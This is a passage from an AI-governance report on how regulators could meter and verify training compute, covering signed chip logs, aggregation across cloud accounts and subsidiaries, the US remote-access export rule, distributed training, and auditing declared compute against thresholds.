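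More frequent readings carry a greater risk of exposing confidential information. Kimpson and colleagues cite researchers who recovered model designs from a GPU's magnetic emissions or performance counters. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's parameters or reconstructed users' text. Once-per-second readings are much coarser, and Rahman and Tajdari describe theirs as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or parameters. Leaving these out is a reasonable protection against copying the model, but the readings would still show when a run started, how often it failed and when it ended, which a competitor could use to guess a release date. Monfared and colleagues include protecting model designs and training data among the requirements for any monitoring of GPU use.

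The hourly sums suggested earlier for confidential computing would avoid these leaks, but they would not separate training from inference. One design would keep the per-second readings inside protected hardware, run the classifier there and sign a sum for each category of work. Each hourly record could then contain four operation counts, for training, generation for training, inference and other work. At eight bytes each, the counts would add about 1.5 GB to the example's log.

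The hardware must protect the classifier as well as the meter, because a developer could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore ask for a check that the operator hasn't replaced the monitoring software.

Developers would reasonably want to inspect a classifier that could put them over a legal threshold. But Rahman and Tajdari's last round shows how much an attacker gains from studying one. If a published classifier were fixed in the chip, the attacker would have years to practise evading it. The regulator would need to be able to update the classifier and apply the new version to old readings.

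The developer could keep those readings itself, encrypted, and include a fingerprint of them in each hourly record. The readings would total about 6 TB, which fits on one hard drive. If the totals looked wrong, the verifier could ask for the readings from particular hours and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had edited them. An honest developer could use the same readings to contest a false alarm. The regulator could examine them on the developer's premises, so the detailed log would never leave the building.

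Even the four totals would reveal to a competitor how much of its business a company devotes to serving users, so the regulator would have to keep them confidential. The hardware could release even less, such as only a signed statement that the training total was below 10^26. That would protect the developer better, but the regulator could no longer tell whether the declared 6×10^25 was accurate, or notice a total approaching the threshold.

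## Adding up use across accounts and cloud providers

A signed total for one chip, or even one account, can be accurate and still cover only a fraction of the compute a developer used. The developer in the example might have rented its 20,000 chips through several accounts, at several cloud providers and in the names of several companies. Every provider could then hand over a complete and accurate log, and the total in each log would still be far below the threshold.

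### From a chip's log to a customer's log

The account label in a chip's hourly record comes from the provider's systems, so a customer's log also depends on the provider's allocation record, a list of which account held which chips and when. One line might assign chips 7,305 to 7,312, which share a server, to account 0417 from 1 January to 10 April 2027. For each signed hourly record, a verifier looks up the chip and hour in this list and adds the record's count to that account's total.

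The provider should also sign the allocation record and file it soon after each month ends, before it knows which customers it will be questioned about. Because the signed counts fix the total work done by the provider's chips, a provider that wanted to understate one customer's share would have to assign the difference to another account or to its own use. A real customer with a monthly statement would notice operations it never ran. The provider could invent a customer instead, so the regulator should check that the companies behind large accounts exist.

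Renting whole servers is the simplest arrangement. The only complication is that a server may switch accounts partway through an hour, and the chip can handle this by closing its record early whenever the account label changes.

Several customers can also share a chip. NVIDIA lets an operator divide an H100 into as many as seven partitions, each with its own cores and memory, and a meter with one counter per chip can't split its total among them. Dividing the total in proportion to partition size would be a guess, because one tenant may be busy while the others are idle. The meter would need a counter for each partition, or the regulator would have to attribute the chip's whole count to every tenant. The second option would be unfair, but that would rarely matter, since a developer training a frontier model has little reason to rent partitions of a chip.

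A reseller rents capacity from a provider and rents it out again, so the provider's allocation record identifies the reseller but not the reseller's customers. The reseller therefore has to sign its own allocation record, as does any customer who sublets the capacity again. If each layer reports separately, the same hour of work appears under two or three names. These duplicates would be hard to find in billing totals, but a verifier can remove them from signed records because each record carries the chip's identity and a sequence number.

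A developer that owns its chips writes the allocation record itself, with no provider to contradict it, so it could falsely claim that a tenant did part of the work. A sensible default would be to attribute all use of the chips to the registered owner unless a tenant confirms its share.

That default needs an ownership record that somebody else keeps, such as the manufacturer's sales records. Outsiders can already trace many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and the example's 20,000 chips would be only 0.6% of that group.

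| Arrangement | The chip signs | The provider signs | Who else signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole servers | Operations per hour, with the account label | Which account had which chips, and when | The customer, to confirm its monthly total |
| Shared chips | Operations per partition, if the meter separates them | Which account had which partition | The customer, to confirm its monthly total |
| Resold capacity | Operations per hour, with the reseller's label | The allocation to the reseller | The reseller, to name the user, and the user, to confirm |
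| Developer's own chips | Operations per hour | Nothing, as there is no provider | The developer, for its allocations, and the seller, to confirm the owner |

### Five accounts at three providers

Suppose the 48 million chip-hours in the example are split across five accounts. The last column gives each account's share of the declared 6×10^25 operations, assuming all the chips were equally busy.

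| Provider | Account holder | Chip-hours | Most it could do in 16-bit arithmetic | Share of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | 16 million | 5.7×10^25 | 2×10^25 |
| B | A research subsidiary | 12 million | 4.3×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 |
| C | A foreign subsidiary | 10 million | 3.6×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 |
| B | The developer | 6 million | 2.1×10^25 | 0.75×10^25 |
| A | A reseller, for the developer | 4 million | 1.4×10^25 | 0.5×10^25 |
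| All | | 48 million | 1.71×10^26 | 6×10^25 |

The largest account has 16 million chip-hours, and 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic need 28 million, so a regulator who checked accounts one at a time would clear all five. Adding up accounts by provider gives 20, 18 and 10 million, and adding up the accounts in the developer's own name gives 22 million, so these totals are also too low.

The result changes only when the regulator adds up all the use under the same parent company at all three providers. The four accounts belonging to the developer and its subsidiaries total 44 million chip-hours, enough for 1.57×10^26 operations. Including the reseller's account brings the maximum to 1.71×10^26.

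The reseller's small account can still determine whether the total crosses the threshold. If the chips averaged 61% of their peak, the five accounts together would have performed about 1.05×10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. Without the reseller's 4 million chip-hours, the signed total would be 9.6×10^25, just below it.

In 8-bit arithmetic, where half as many hours are enough, the 16-million-hour account could cross the threshold on its own.

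### What the sum requires

Each provider has its own account numbers, and company names can be spelled in many ways, so the providers need a common identifier for customers. Banks already use one to identify companies in financial trades, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier. In the example, the developer and its two subsidiaries would each have a different code.

Connecting the three codes requires ownership records and a rule for interpreting them. The obvious rule is to attribute a subsidiary's compute to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. California's SB 53 already includes affiliates' revenue in its $500 million test. Joint ventures are harder to attribute. If two developers each own half of a company that rents 10,000 chips, attributing half of the chips' operations to each developer might keep both below the compute threshold. Attributing all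 the operations to each parent would overstate both totals, but that is the safer error for a first screen, and the parents could then show who trained what.

Providers also need to report over the same periods, and the regulator has to carry totals forward. The 100-day rental comes to 14.9 million chip-hours in January, 13.4 million in February, 14.9 million in March and 4.8 million in April. No month reaches 28 million, so a regulator who reset the total each month would never see a problem. With hourly records, a verifier can add up use over any period, including one that matches a training run continued from saved weights.

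Finally, one body has to see all the totals, and none of the three threshold laws creates such a body. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would have compute providers check who their customers are, five would require reports of compute use, and only one would do both. A regulator needs both because customer checks alone don't show how much compute each customer used, and usage reports alone could make one customer look like five unrelated accounts.

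### Matching customers without sharing client lists

Cloud providers compete with one another, and a list of clients and their usage is valuable. The simplest arrangement is for every provider to report to the regulator in confidence, so that no provider sees another's list. Setting a minimum usage for reporting would keep most customers out of the reports. If providers reported only customers with more than a million chip-hours in total, a developer would need at least 29 unreported accounts to reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 15 in 8-bit. A minimum would also partly address O'Gara and colleagues' concern that careless use of hardware mechanisms could increase government surveillance.

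Some providers may not want the matching body to know their customers' names. They could send only a hash (fingerprint) of each customer's identifier, and the body could add up the entries with matching fingerprints. However, company identifiers are public, so anyone could hash them all and look up which customer each fingerprint belongs to.

A secret key solves this, provided that neither the matching body nor the providers hold it. Cryptographers call the method an oblivious pseudorandom function, and it takes four steps:

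1. The provider converts the customer's identifier into a number, *h*, in a system of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy but undoing it is infeasible.
2. It chooses a random number, *r*, and sends *h^r* to an independent key holder, who cannot work out *h* from it.
3. The key holder raises this to its secret power, *k*, and returns *h^(rk)*.
4. The provider removes *r*, which leaves *h^k*, the customer's token.

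All three providers in the example would get the same token for the parent company. Each would send the token and the customer's total to the matching body. If the reseller had named its client, the matching body would find 48 million chip-hours under one token and could then require the three providers to identify the customer. Customers with small totals would remain anonymous.

The protection fails if the key holder and the matching body cooperate, because together they could compute the token of every known company. A more practical weakness is that each provider must identify the customer's parent company before it makes the token. If provider C didn't know its customer was a subsidiary, it would produce a different token, and the matching body couldn't detect the error. A regulator who receives names can look up the ownership and correct the mistake. For a national regulator with a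 duty of confidentiality, plain reports with names, above a minimum size, therefore seem better. The tokens make more sense between countries that don't trust each other with company names.

### The American rule on remote access

The United States now has a rule that adds up computing power by owner across several sites. BIS (2026) announced it in November 2026 to stop companies from using chips remotely in third countries to get around US export controls. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they had apparently been able to rent them in Southeast Asia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

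A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its 16-bit rate is half as high, but each operation has twice as many bits, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the dispute over 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that complicates counting operations.

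Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. At 15,832 TPP per H100, 758 H100s exceed the limit of 12 million. A customer renting whole servers of eight would cross it at the 95th server, with 760 chips. Even the smallest account in the example, with about 1,670 chips, would be at more than twice the limit if the developer were a company that the rule covers.

The rule meets most of the requirements for adding up use without using signed logs. It attributes compute to the ultimate parent, and a supplier must be able to show how the data center checks its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), interprets this as extending the ultimate-parent test beyond ownership. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A regulator of training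 compute could apply the same presumption to accounts whose real owner a provider can't identify.

Subletting does not avoid the limit, because the rule applies to a data center's customer outside the listed countries if that customer trains or helps train models for a covered company, or provides models to it. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises data centers to contractually prohibit resale for restricted use, keep the right to audit, and track the compute allocated to each customer group across linked sites.

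Sites are linked if physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The rule leaves open whether an operator must add together the computing power rented by separate restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site, or 7.9 million TPP each. The operator needs no license if it counts them separately, but their combined total is 15.8 million TPP.

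The sum also covers only the linked group. A company could rent 740 H100s from each of 27 unconnected providers and control almost 20,000 chips without crossing the limit at any of them. The rule still allows BIS to notify particular companies that they need a license, but BIS would first have to find out about the arrangement.

An older export control might catch some of these rentals. BIS now reads a 2023 rule as requiring a license to export chips to a data center where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. Renting 740 H100s would exceed that share at a data center with 1,000 of them, but not at one with 2,000.

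BIS does not receive regular totals of remote use. The closest equivalent is a monthly report on chips sold to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, and the product, quantity, TPP and date (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). All suppliers file by the first business day of the following month. The same form would work quite well for usage reports if it had a column for operations.

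The rule has a large gap as a model for California or New York because it doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed a bill meant to extend BIS's authority to remote access.

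### Capacity and cumulative use

The 12 million limit applies to the capacity available to a customer, however they use it, while a training threshold applies to the total computation done since the run began. A customer can therefore exceed one without exceeding the other, as these cases show for H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Over 12 million? | Most operations possible | Could it reach 10^26? |
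|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 chips for one day | 12.7 million | Yes | 6.8×10^22 | No |
| 1,670 chips for 100 days | 26.4 million | Yes | 1.4×10^25 | No |
| 750 chips for five years | 11.9 million | No | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| 20,000 chips for 100 days | 317 million | Yes | 1.71×10^26 | Yes |

The five-year case is unlikely because the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. The gap is more realistic at the European threshold of 10^25 operations, which the same 750 chips could reach in 156 days at peak speed, or about 15 months at the example's 35% utilisation.

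A capacity limit is much easier to administer, because a supplier can apply it before shipping anything, using a list of chips and customers, without metering use. It suits export control, which aims to deny access. It would be a crude way to apply a duty about a particular model, because a company can rent 800 chips to serve users without training a model on them.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a license, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports. That is about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repealed most of it. The yearly limit would have had the same problem as monthly compute totals, because a buyer could have imported 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January, then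 run them all together.

A customer's log could support a limit on either capacity or cumulative use. The allocation record gives the number of chips the customer held each hour, and multiplying that number by each chip's TPP gives the customer's capacity. The signed counts give the customer's cumulative use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. A signed allocation record would provide a way to do this.

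The regulator would still have to decide whether to count a customer's average or peak use. A customer that holds 400 H100s for most of the year and 1,000 for one week averages about 6.5 million TPP but peaks at 15.8 million. Since the November rule refers to access above 12 million TPP, the peak seems the natural measure, and an operator that relied on monthly averages would miss that week's use above the threshold.

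## Adding up a training run that is split over time or sites

Adding up all the compute a company used gives a total for that company, but the legal thresholds apply to individual models. Either total can be the larger one, as these cases show.

| Case | Highest total for one owner | Highest total for one model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains one model with 6×10^25 operations | 6×10^25 | 6×10^25 |
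| The developer trains two unrelated models with 6×10^25 each | 1.2×10^26 | 6×10^25 |
| The developer trains a model with 6×10^25, and an unrelated company continues its training with 5×10^25 | 6×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |

A regulator who relied on the owner's total would wrongly suspect the developer of the two unrelated models and miss the model that two companies trained in turn. The total is still a good first check, because a company that used fewer than 10^26 operations and trained from scratch cannot have produced a model above that threshold. For anything more, the regulator has to know which chips contributed to which model. Petrie and colleagues want chips to be able to combine their records into a claim about a single model, for example that its training took less than a stated number of operations.

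### How one model's training gets divided

Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a file with the model's current parameters and whatever else the program needs to resume. Anyone who has the file can continue training months later, on other chips and under another account. An hourly record looks the same whether the job started from random parameters or from a checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could therefore present successive parts of one run as unrelated runs.

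Recording a fingerprint of the parameters at the start and end of every job would let the verifier add up split training runs by honest developers. If one job's starting fingerprint matched another's final one, that would prove the two belong together. But a dishonest developer could avoid a match by changing a single parameter in the file between jobs, which produces a completely different fingerprint. A mismatch therefore wouldn't prove that two jobs are separate.

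A developer can also train one model at several sites at once. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results at every step, roughly once a second, which requires very fast links. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo avoid this by having each site train its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then average their parameter changes, apply the average to the shared model and start again from the result. Each site's log looks like the log of a complete, smaller training run. Ansari compares dividing a run between cloud providers in this way to structuring, in which criminals split a large sum into deposits too small for banks to report.

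Training a small model on a larger teacher model's outputs, the loophole described earlier, also divides the work. A rule that counted the teacher's training would need a record linking the two models, but the only thing that passed between them may be a text file.

### How far distant sites can share a run

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was the largest training run over the public internet that its developers knew of in March 2026. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and each was expected to contribute at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The participants repeatedly trained separately for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so the exchanges left about 94.5% of the time for computing. The compute formula needs a different figure, the share of their peak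 rate that the chips reached.

Lidin and colleagues also describe two earlier training runs over the internet. Applying the European Commission's formula (6 × parameters × tokens) to the published sizes gives a rough estimate of their compute.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 82% |
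| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 94.5% |
| The declared run in the example | 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6×10^25 | Not applicable |

Covenant-72B used about 1/125 of the declared compute and 1/20 of the European threshold. Its test scores were close to those of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the models' data and training recipes differ. The results show that the method works for a fairly large model, but they are not evidence that it can produce one as good as the best current models.

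Google researchers have tested a similar method on smaller models under more controlled conditions. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided training among eight groups of chips that did not wait for one another. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters performed about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continued on the surviving chips.

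Honest developers therefore have good reasons to split a run, so a regulator should not treat splitting as a sign of evasion. Douillard and colleagues also mixed two types of Google's TPUs in one run, and in another test simulated extra groups of chips joining for part of the training. Any method of adding up a run has to handle different types of chips, as well as chips that join or leave during training.

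If the example's developer could match Covenant-72B's efficiency at five sites of 4,000 chips, the 100-day run would take about 106 days. Covenant-72B's participants compressed the updates they exchanged by a factor of more than 146, by sending only the largest changes and storing each at very low precision. At the same compression, an update for a model with 500 billion parameters would be about 14 GB. Sending one every 21 minutes takes less than 100 megabits per second, which many home connections support. A cloud provider that looked only for heavy traffic between data centers would probably not notice these updates, though nobody has shown that the method works at this scale.

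Adding up compute by owner can also miss a run's total when the run has no single owner. *Distributed training* usually means that one organisation controls several data centers. In decentralised training, no single party is in control and new participants can join without anyone's approval, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which notes that no training system is yet fully decentralised. Covenant-72B was partly decentralised. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, an average of 17 at a time, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger) coordinated them. Adding up each participant's use separately would give a small total for each participant but not the total for the model.

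Ansari cites Mueller, a sceptic who argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This objection is stronger against methods that look for unusually large clusters than against meters inside chips, which work equally well in a small building. But it also applies to meters if enough chips lack them.

### Counting the operations behind a result

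Petrie and Aarne propose a way to add up a run by following the data between chips. It relies on the guarantee processor described earlier, which they call an interlock when everything that enters or leaves the accelerator has to pass through it. Each interlock keeps a FLOP log, a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data its own accelerator now holds, with a count of operations for each. The method has four steps:

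1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier for the accelerator and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock puts its entire FLOP log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. If a session is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

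The restart stops a developer from leaving a half-trained model in memory while the count resets to zero. After that, the interlock keeps the count for its own accelerator up to date.

Sending a single running total with the data would count the same work repeatedly. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The last row below extends the example by one exchange.

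| Event | Single running total | FLOP log with one entry per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and does 1,000 | B has 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000, so 3,000 in total |
| A does 500 more and sends the result to B | B has 3,000 + 5,500 = 8,500 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000, so 3,500 in total |

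The running total reaches 5,000 after only 3,000 operations because B's figure already includes A's first 2,000, which are then counted again. The error grows with every exchange. If this double counting doubled the total at each training step, the count would be about 10^30 times too high after 100 steps. Keeping the larger of two running totals would undercount, since two chips that did 2,000 and 1,500 operations in parallel would report 2,000 instead of 3,500.

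The log stays small because each entry is short. A session identifier takes 16 bytes, the count takes 12, and one more bit shows whether the source is a chip or outside data. That makes about 28 bytes per chip, or 28 MB for a million chips, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. The example's 20,000 chips would need about 0.6 MB. Accelerators often exchange gigabytes at a time, so this adds little. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of the programs on every chip would produce about 10 GB per second for a million chips, faster than a solid-state drive can write.

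Restarts could make the log grow, because each one creates a new session. If each of the 800 failures assumed earlier forced all 20,000 chips to restart, the log would reach 16 million entries, or about 450 MB. If only the failed server's eight chips restarted each time, the log would gain 6,400 entries. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate chips could summarise groups of entries. This would help with long runs, but the summary would no longer show each source separately.

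Because the log goes out first, a chip could do more work during a long transfer that affects the end of that transfer but does not appear in the log. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds it. Incoming data would wait until the transfer finished. The allowance does not build up, because receivers keep the highest count for a session and never add its counts together. For an H100, one second's allowance at the 16-bit peak is about 10^15 operations. Across 20,000 chips, that is 2×10^19, a negligible part of 6×10^25.

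When a checkpoint leaves the cluster, the interlock can sign a certificate containing its full log. Another cluster, even one owned by a different company, could then load the checkpoint with its certificate and continue from the earlier counts. The detailed log also helps avoid double counting when training branches and rejoins. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5×10^25 operations, continues it in two separate branches with 0.5×10^25 each, and averages the two results. Adding the branches' totals would count the base training twice and give 1.1×10^26, which is above the threshold. Both branches' logs list the same base sessions, so these can be counted once, for a correct total of 6×10^25.

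### Data that comes from outside

Training needs data that no metered chip produced, such as text from the web. A developer could disguise a checkpoint from another cluster as ordinary data, so that the operations used to produce it would not be counted. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering. Their basic defence is to log the amount of all outside data and a hash (fingerprint) of it. The hash takes 32 bytes and does not reveal the data.

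An auditor could then inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking its sources, and sign a statement that people produced it. The verifier would accept the entry if the hash in the auditor's statement matched the one in the log. Under European rules, the auditor would need a slightly broader test, because the Commission also leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data.

Sampling the data a site receives seems more promising than checking the amount. At four bytes per token, the example's 20 trillion training tokens would take up about 80 TB. If the site also secretly received a 14 GB update from another site every 21 minutes for 100 days, the updates would add about 93 TB. The total would be only about twice what a regulator might expect, and a developer could explain the excess as images or video. A random sample would quickly show that much of it was neither.

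Petrie and Aarne also suggest delaying the use of outside data. An auditor would confirm having seen the hash some months earlier, or the developer would show that it had been on a public blockchain for that long. In their example, chips stop after 10^26 operations and outside data is delayed by three months. A developer who wanted to train a model with 10^27 operations would need ten runs, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint. The delays would total 30 months if the first run's training data were also delayed, or 27 months if only the nine later runs were.

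The deterrent effect depends on the size of the cluster. The 20,000 chips in the example would take 100 days to do 10^26 operations at 58% utilisation, so ten such runs would take 33 months without delays and nearly twice that with them. A cluster ten times larger could finish all ten in just over three months without delays, but would need about 30 months with them.

For a compute report, though, a delay lets uncounted work into the model once the wait is over. A developer could train a model with 5.5×10^25 operations, wait three months, load the checkpoint as outside data and do another 5.5×10^25. The final log would show half of the true 1.1×10^26. Some developers might accept a three-month wait to avoid the legal duties. The log would still contain the checkpoint's hash, so a regulator could require the developer to produce the file. Because of this serious flaw in delays, the auditor's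 statement is the better rule for threshold laws, with delays at most as an extra precaution.

Petrie and Aarne think a delay of only seconds might stop separate clusters from secretly training one model in parallel. This is probably true of ordinary training, where chips exchange results at every step. But Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates only once every 21 minutes, so a five-second delay would have slowed them by about 0.4%.

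Some data, such as users' questions, has to enter without an explanation. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts but keep a running total. A limit of 1 GB a day would work well against a smuggled checkpoint, since one with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 1,000 days to enter. That limit would probably be too strict for a large cluster that serves the public, so it would have to depend on what the chips were doing.

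### Where the count can go wrong

The method assumes that all data passes through an interlock, that the interlock's enclosure stays intact, and that the local count is correct. The first assumption may be the hardest to meet. Petrie and Aarne consider a modified network card the most promising way for outside engineers to build an interlock, but the chips inside a server also exchange data over direct links that bypass the network card. The log might then have to treat the whole server as one source, with a count that covers all eight of its chips.

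Real distributed runs also send their updates through equipment without accelerators. Douillard and colleagues average the updates on ordinary processors, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged theirs through a commercial online storage service. Storage is manageable because a signed certificate can accompany a file, but averaging is harder because it produces a new file that matches none of the certificates. Unless the processors doing the averaging also ran protected software that merged the logs, every averaged update would come back to the accelerators as outside data.

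A few compromised devices could hide the connection between two sites. O'Gara and colleagues describe this attack on limits to cluster size, in which altered chips secretly pass averaged updates from one cluster to another. It would also work against the FLOP log. Suppose the developer split a run of 1.1×10^26 operations equally between two sites with 10,000 chips each, and altered one interlock at each site to remove the other site's entries. Each log would show 5.5×10^25. Hiding the same work from the chips' own meters would require tampering with thousands of chips, which inspectors would almost certainly find. With only two altered devices among 20,000, an inspector who examined ten would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. The owner's total would still be correct, so the developer would have to claim that it had trained two unrelated models. A regulator should therefore keep both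 totals.

The log can also overcount, because it records every chip that could have influenced the result, however slightly. If a group of chips had done 4×10^25 operations of unrelated work since its last restart and then sent one line of test results to the training cluster, the log would add all 4×10^25 to the run's total. A declared run of 6×10^25 would then appear to reach the threshold. Restarting the chips between jobs would prevent this. Without a restart, the developer could still show where the extra operations came from, because the log lists each session separately.

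The log also includes compute that the European rules let a developer leave out. It includes recomputation, and it includes a teacher model's training if certificates accompany the teacher and its outputs. The teacher's sessions would be fairly easy to subtract because they have their own entries. Recomputation happens in the same sessions as the rest of the training, so the log cannot separate it.

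Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the method might miss work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic data. Suppose ten chips each generate and score their own answers, and only one finds an answer good enough to send. The training cluster's log would include only that chip's operations, although the Commission counts discarded samples too. If the other nine sent anything to the cluster later, even a short message, the log would include their full counts.

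Petrie and Aarne call the method a sketch and report no prototype. The power-measuring prototype mentioned earlier cannot show which chips exchanged data. Their plan for future research still lists counting the operations behind an output as a check to develop.

The closest thing to the FLOP log in an existing training system is the vector clock that Douillard and colleagues use to coordinate their groups of chips. Each group keeps its own step number and the latest step number it knows for every other group, and attaches this list to each message. The structure is nearly the same as the FLOP log's, but it counts steps instead of operations and has one entry per group instead of per chip. Its use in training suggests that sending the list with every message is practical, at least for a small number of groups. However, the developer's own software keeps the clock without any hardware signature.

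## Checking a declaration against the logs

An auditor with the signed logs from a developer's accounts and sites can begin compute accounting, which means comparing all the work the chips could have done with the work declared for them. The auditor then checks whether the difference is large enough for a hidden training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the same test in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly by RAND researchers, and say that declared uses would ideally explain 100% of the compute.

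Suppose the example's training took place at a larger site, where the developer ran 50,000 H100-class chips for 100 days, a total of 120 million chip-hours. The developer declares 48 million of them as training, 60 million as inference and 12 million as idle, and it still declares 6×10^25 operations of training compute.

### The auditor's procedure

1. **List the chips.** The auditor gets every chip's identity and public key from the manufacturer's registry and the providers' allocation records. The list can't come from the logs, because a chip that never reports would be missing from both.
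2. **Check the records.** The site's 120 million hourly records take up about 36 GB. The auditor checks each signature, firmware fingerprint and link to the previous record. At a thousand signatures a second, one processor core would finish in about 33 hours.
3. **Find gaps and silent chips.** The auditor looks for jumps in the sequence numbers and for listed chips that didn't answer the final challenge.
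4. **Add up the chip-hours.** The labelled hours should come to 50,000 × 2,400 = 120 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends a similar check for cloud providers, which would add up each customer's jobs and compare the sum with the hours they billed.
5. **Convert hours to operations.** A signed operation count makes this unnecessary. With hours alone, the usual range of utilisation leaves the declared training on either side of the threshold, as before, and gives 8.5×10^25 to 2.6×10^26 operations for the whole site.
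6. **Compare the result with the declaration.** The developer explains any difference, such as recomputation.
7. **Examine a sample.** The auditor picks random hours from those the developer says were not training and finds out what the chips were doing.

Step 3 needs a rule for chips that stop reporting. If a chip reports again after a gap, its lifetime total shows how much work it did during the gap, so only the label of that work is in doubt. If it never reports again, the auditor can assume that it ran at full speed for the rest of the period.

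This assumption adds little to an honest developer's total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses Meta's Llama 3 data to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, this site would have 2,400 failures, or 24 a day. Even if every failure permanently stopped a chip's logs, halfway through the period on average, the assumption would add only 10^25 16-bit operations, raising the total to 7×10^25, still well below the threshold.

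### Matching chip time to declared work

Baker and colleagues describe three ways a verifier with only sensors outside the chips could decide how much chip time the declared work accounts for. A signed meter would make some of these easier.

The auditor could assume that the developer trained efficiently. At 60% utilisation, 6×10^25 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, so 20 million of the 48 million training hours would be unexplained. That is enough time for another 4.2×10^25 operations, which would put the total over the threshold. But a developer who really did average 35% would fail this test. To avoid false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest using a speed that developers achieve in practice, or helping the developer reach the assumed speed. Such help might suit a treaty between governments, but a domestic regulator is unlikely to want to tune a company's training software.

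The auditor could instead start from the number of operations the hardware performed, which Baker and colleagues would estimate from power use and a signed meter would count directly. However, recomputing activations instead of storing them can add a third to the metered total. A regulator could allow every developer this extra third, but a developer who stored its activations could then use the allowance to hide training. The allowance on a declaration of 6×10^25 operations is 2×10^25, too little to bring the total to the threshold, but the allowance on a declaration of 8×10^25 would be enough.

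Their remaining method matches each job's power pattern to the declared work, as Kimpson's monitor does.

### How many hours to sample

At 35% utilisation, a chip performs about 1.25×10^18 training operations per hour. For the true training total to reach 10^26, about 54% of the hours declared as inference, or 32 million hours, would have to be training in addition to the declared training.

Suppose the auditor picks declared inference hours at random and can tell for certain what the chip did in each. If the developer lied on that scale, each hour picked has a 46% chance of being genuine inference. The chance that six independent picks are all genuine, so that the auditor misses the lie, is 0.46^6, or just under 1%. This chance depends on the share of false hours, not on the size of the site.

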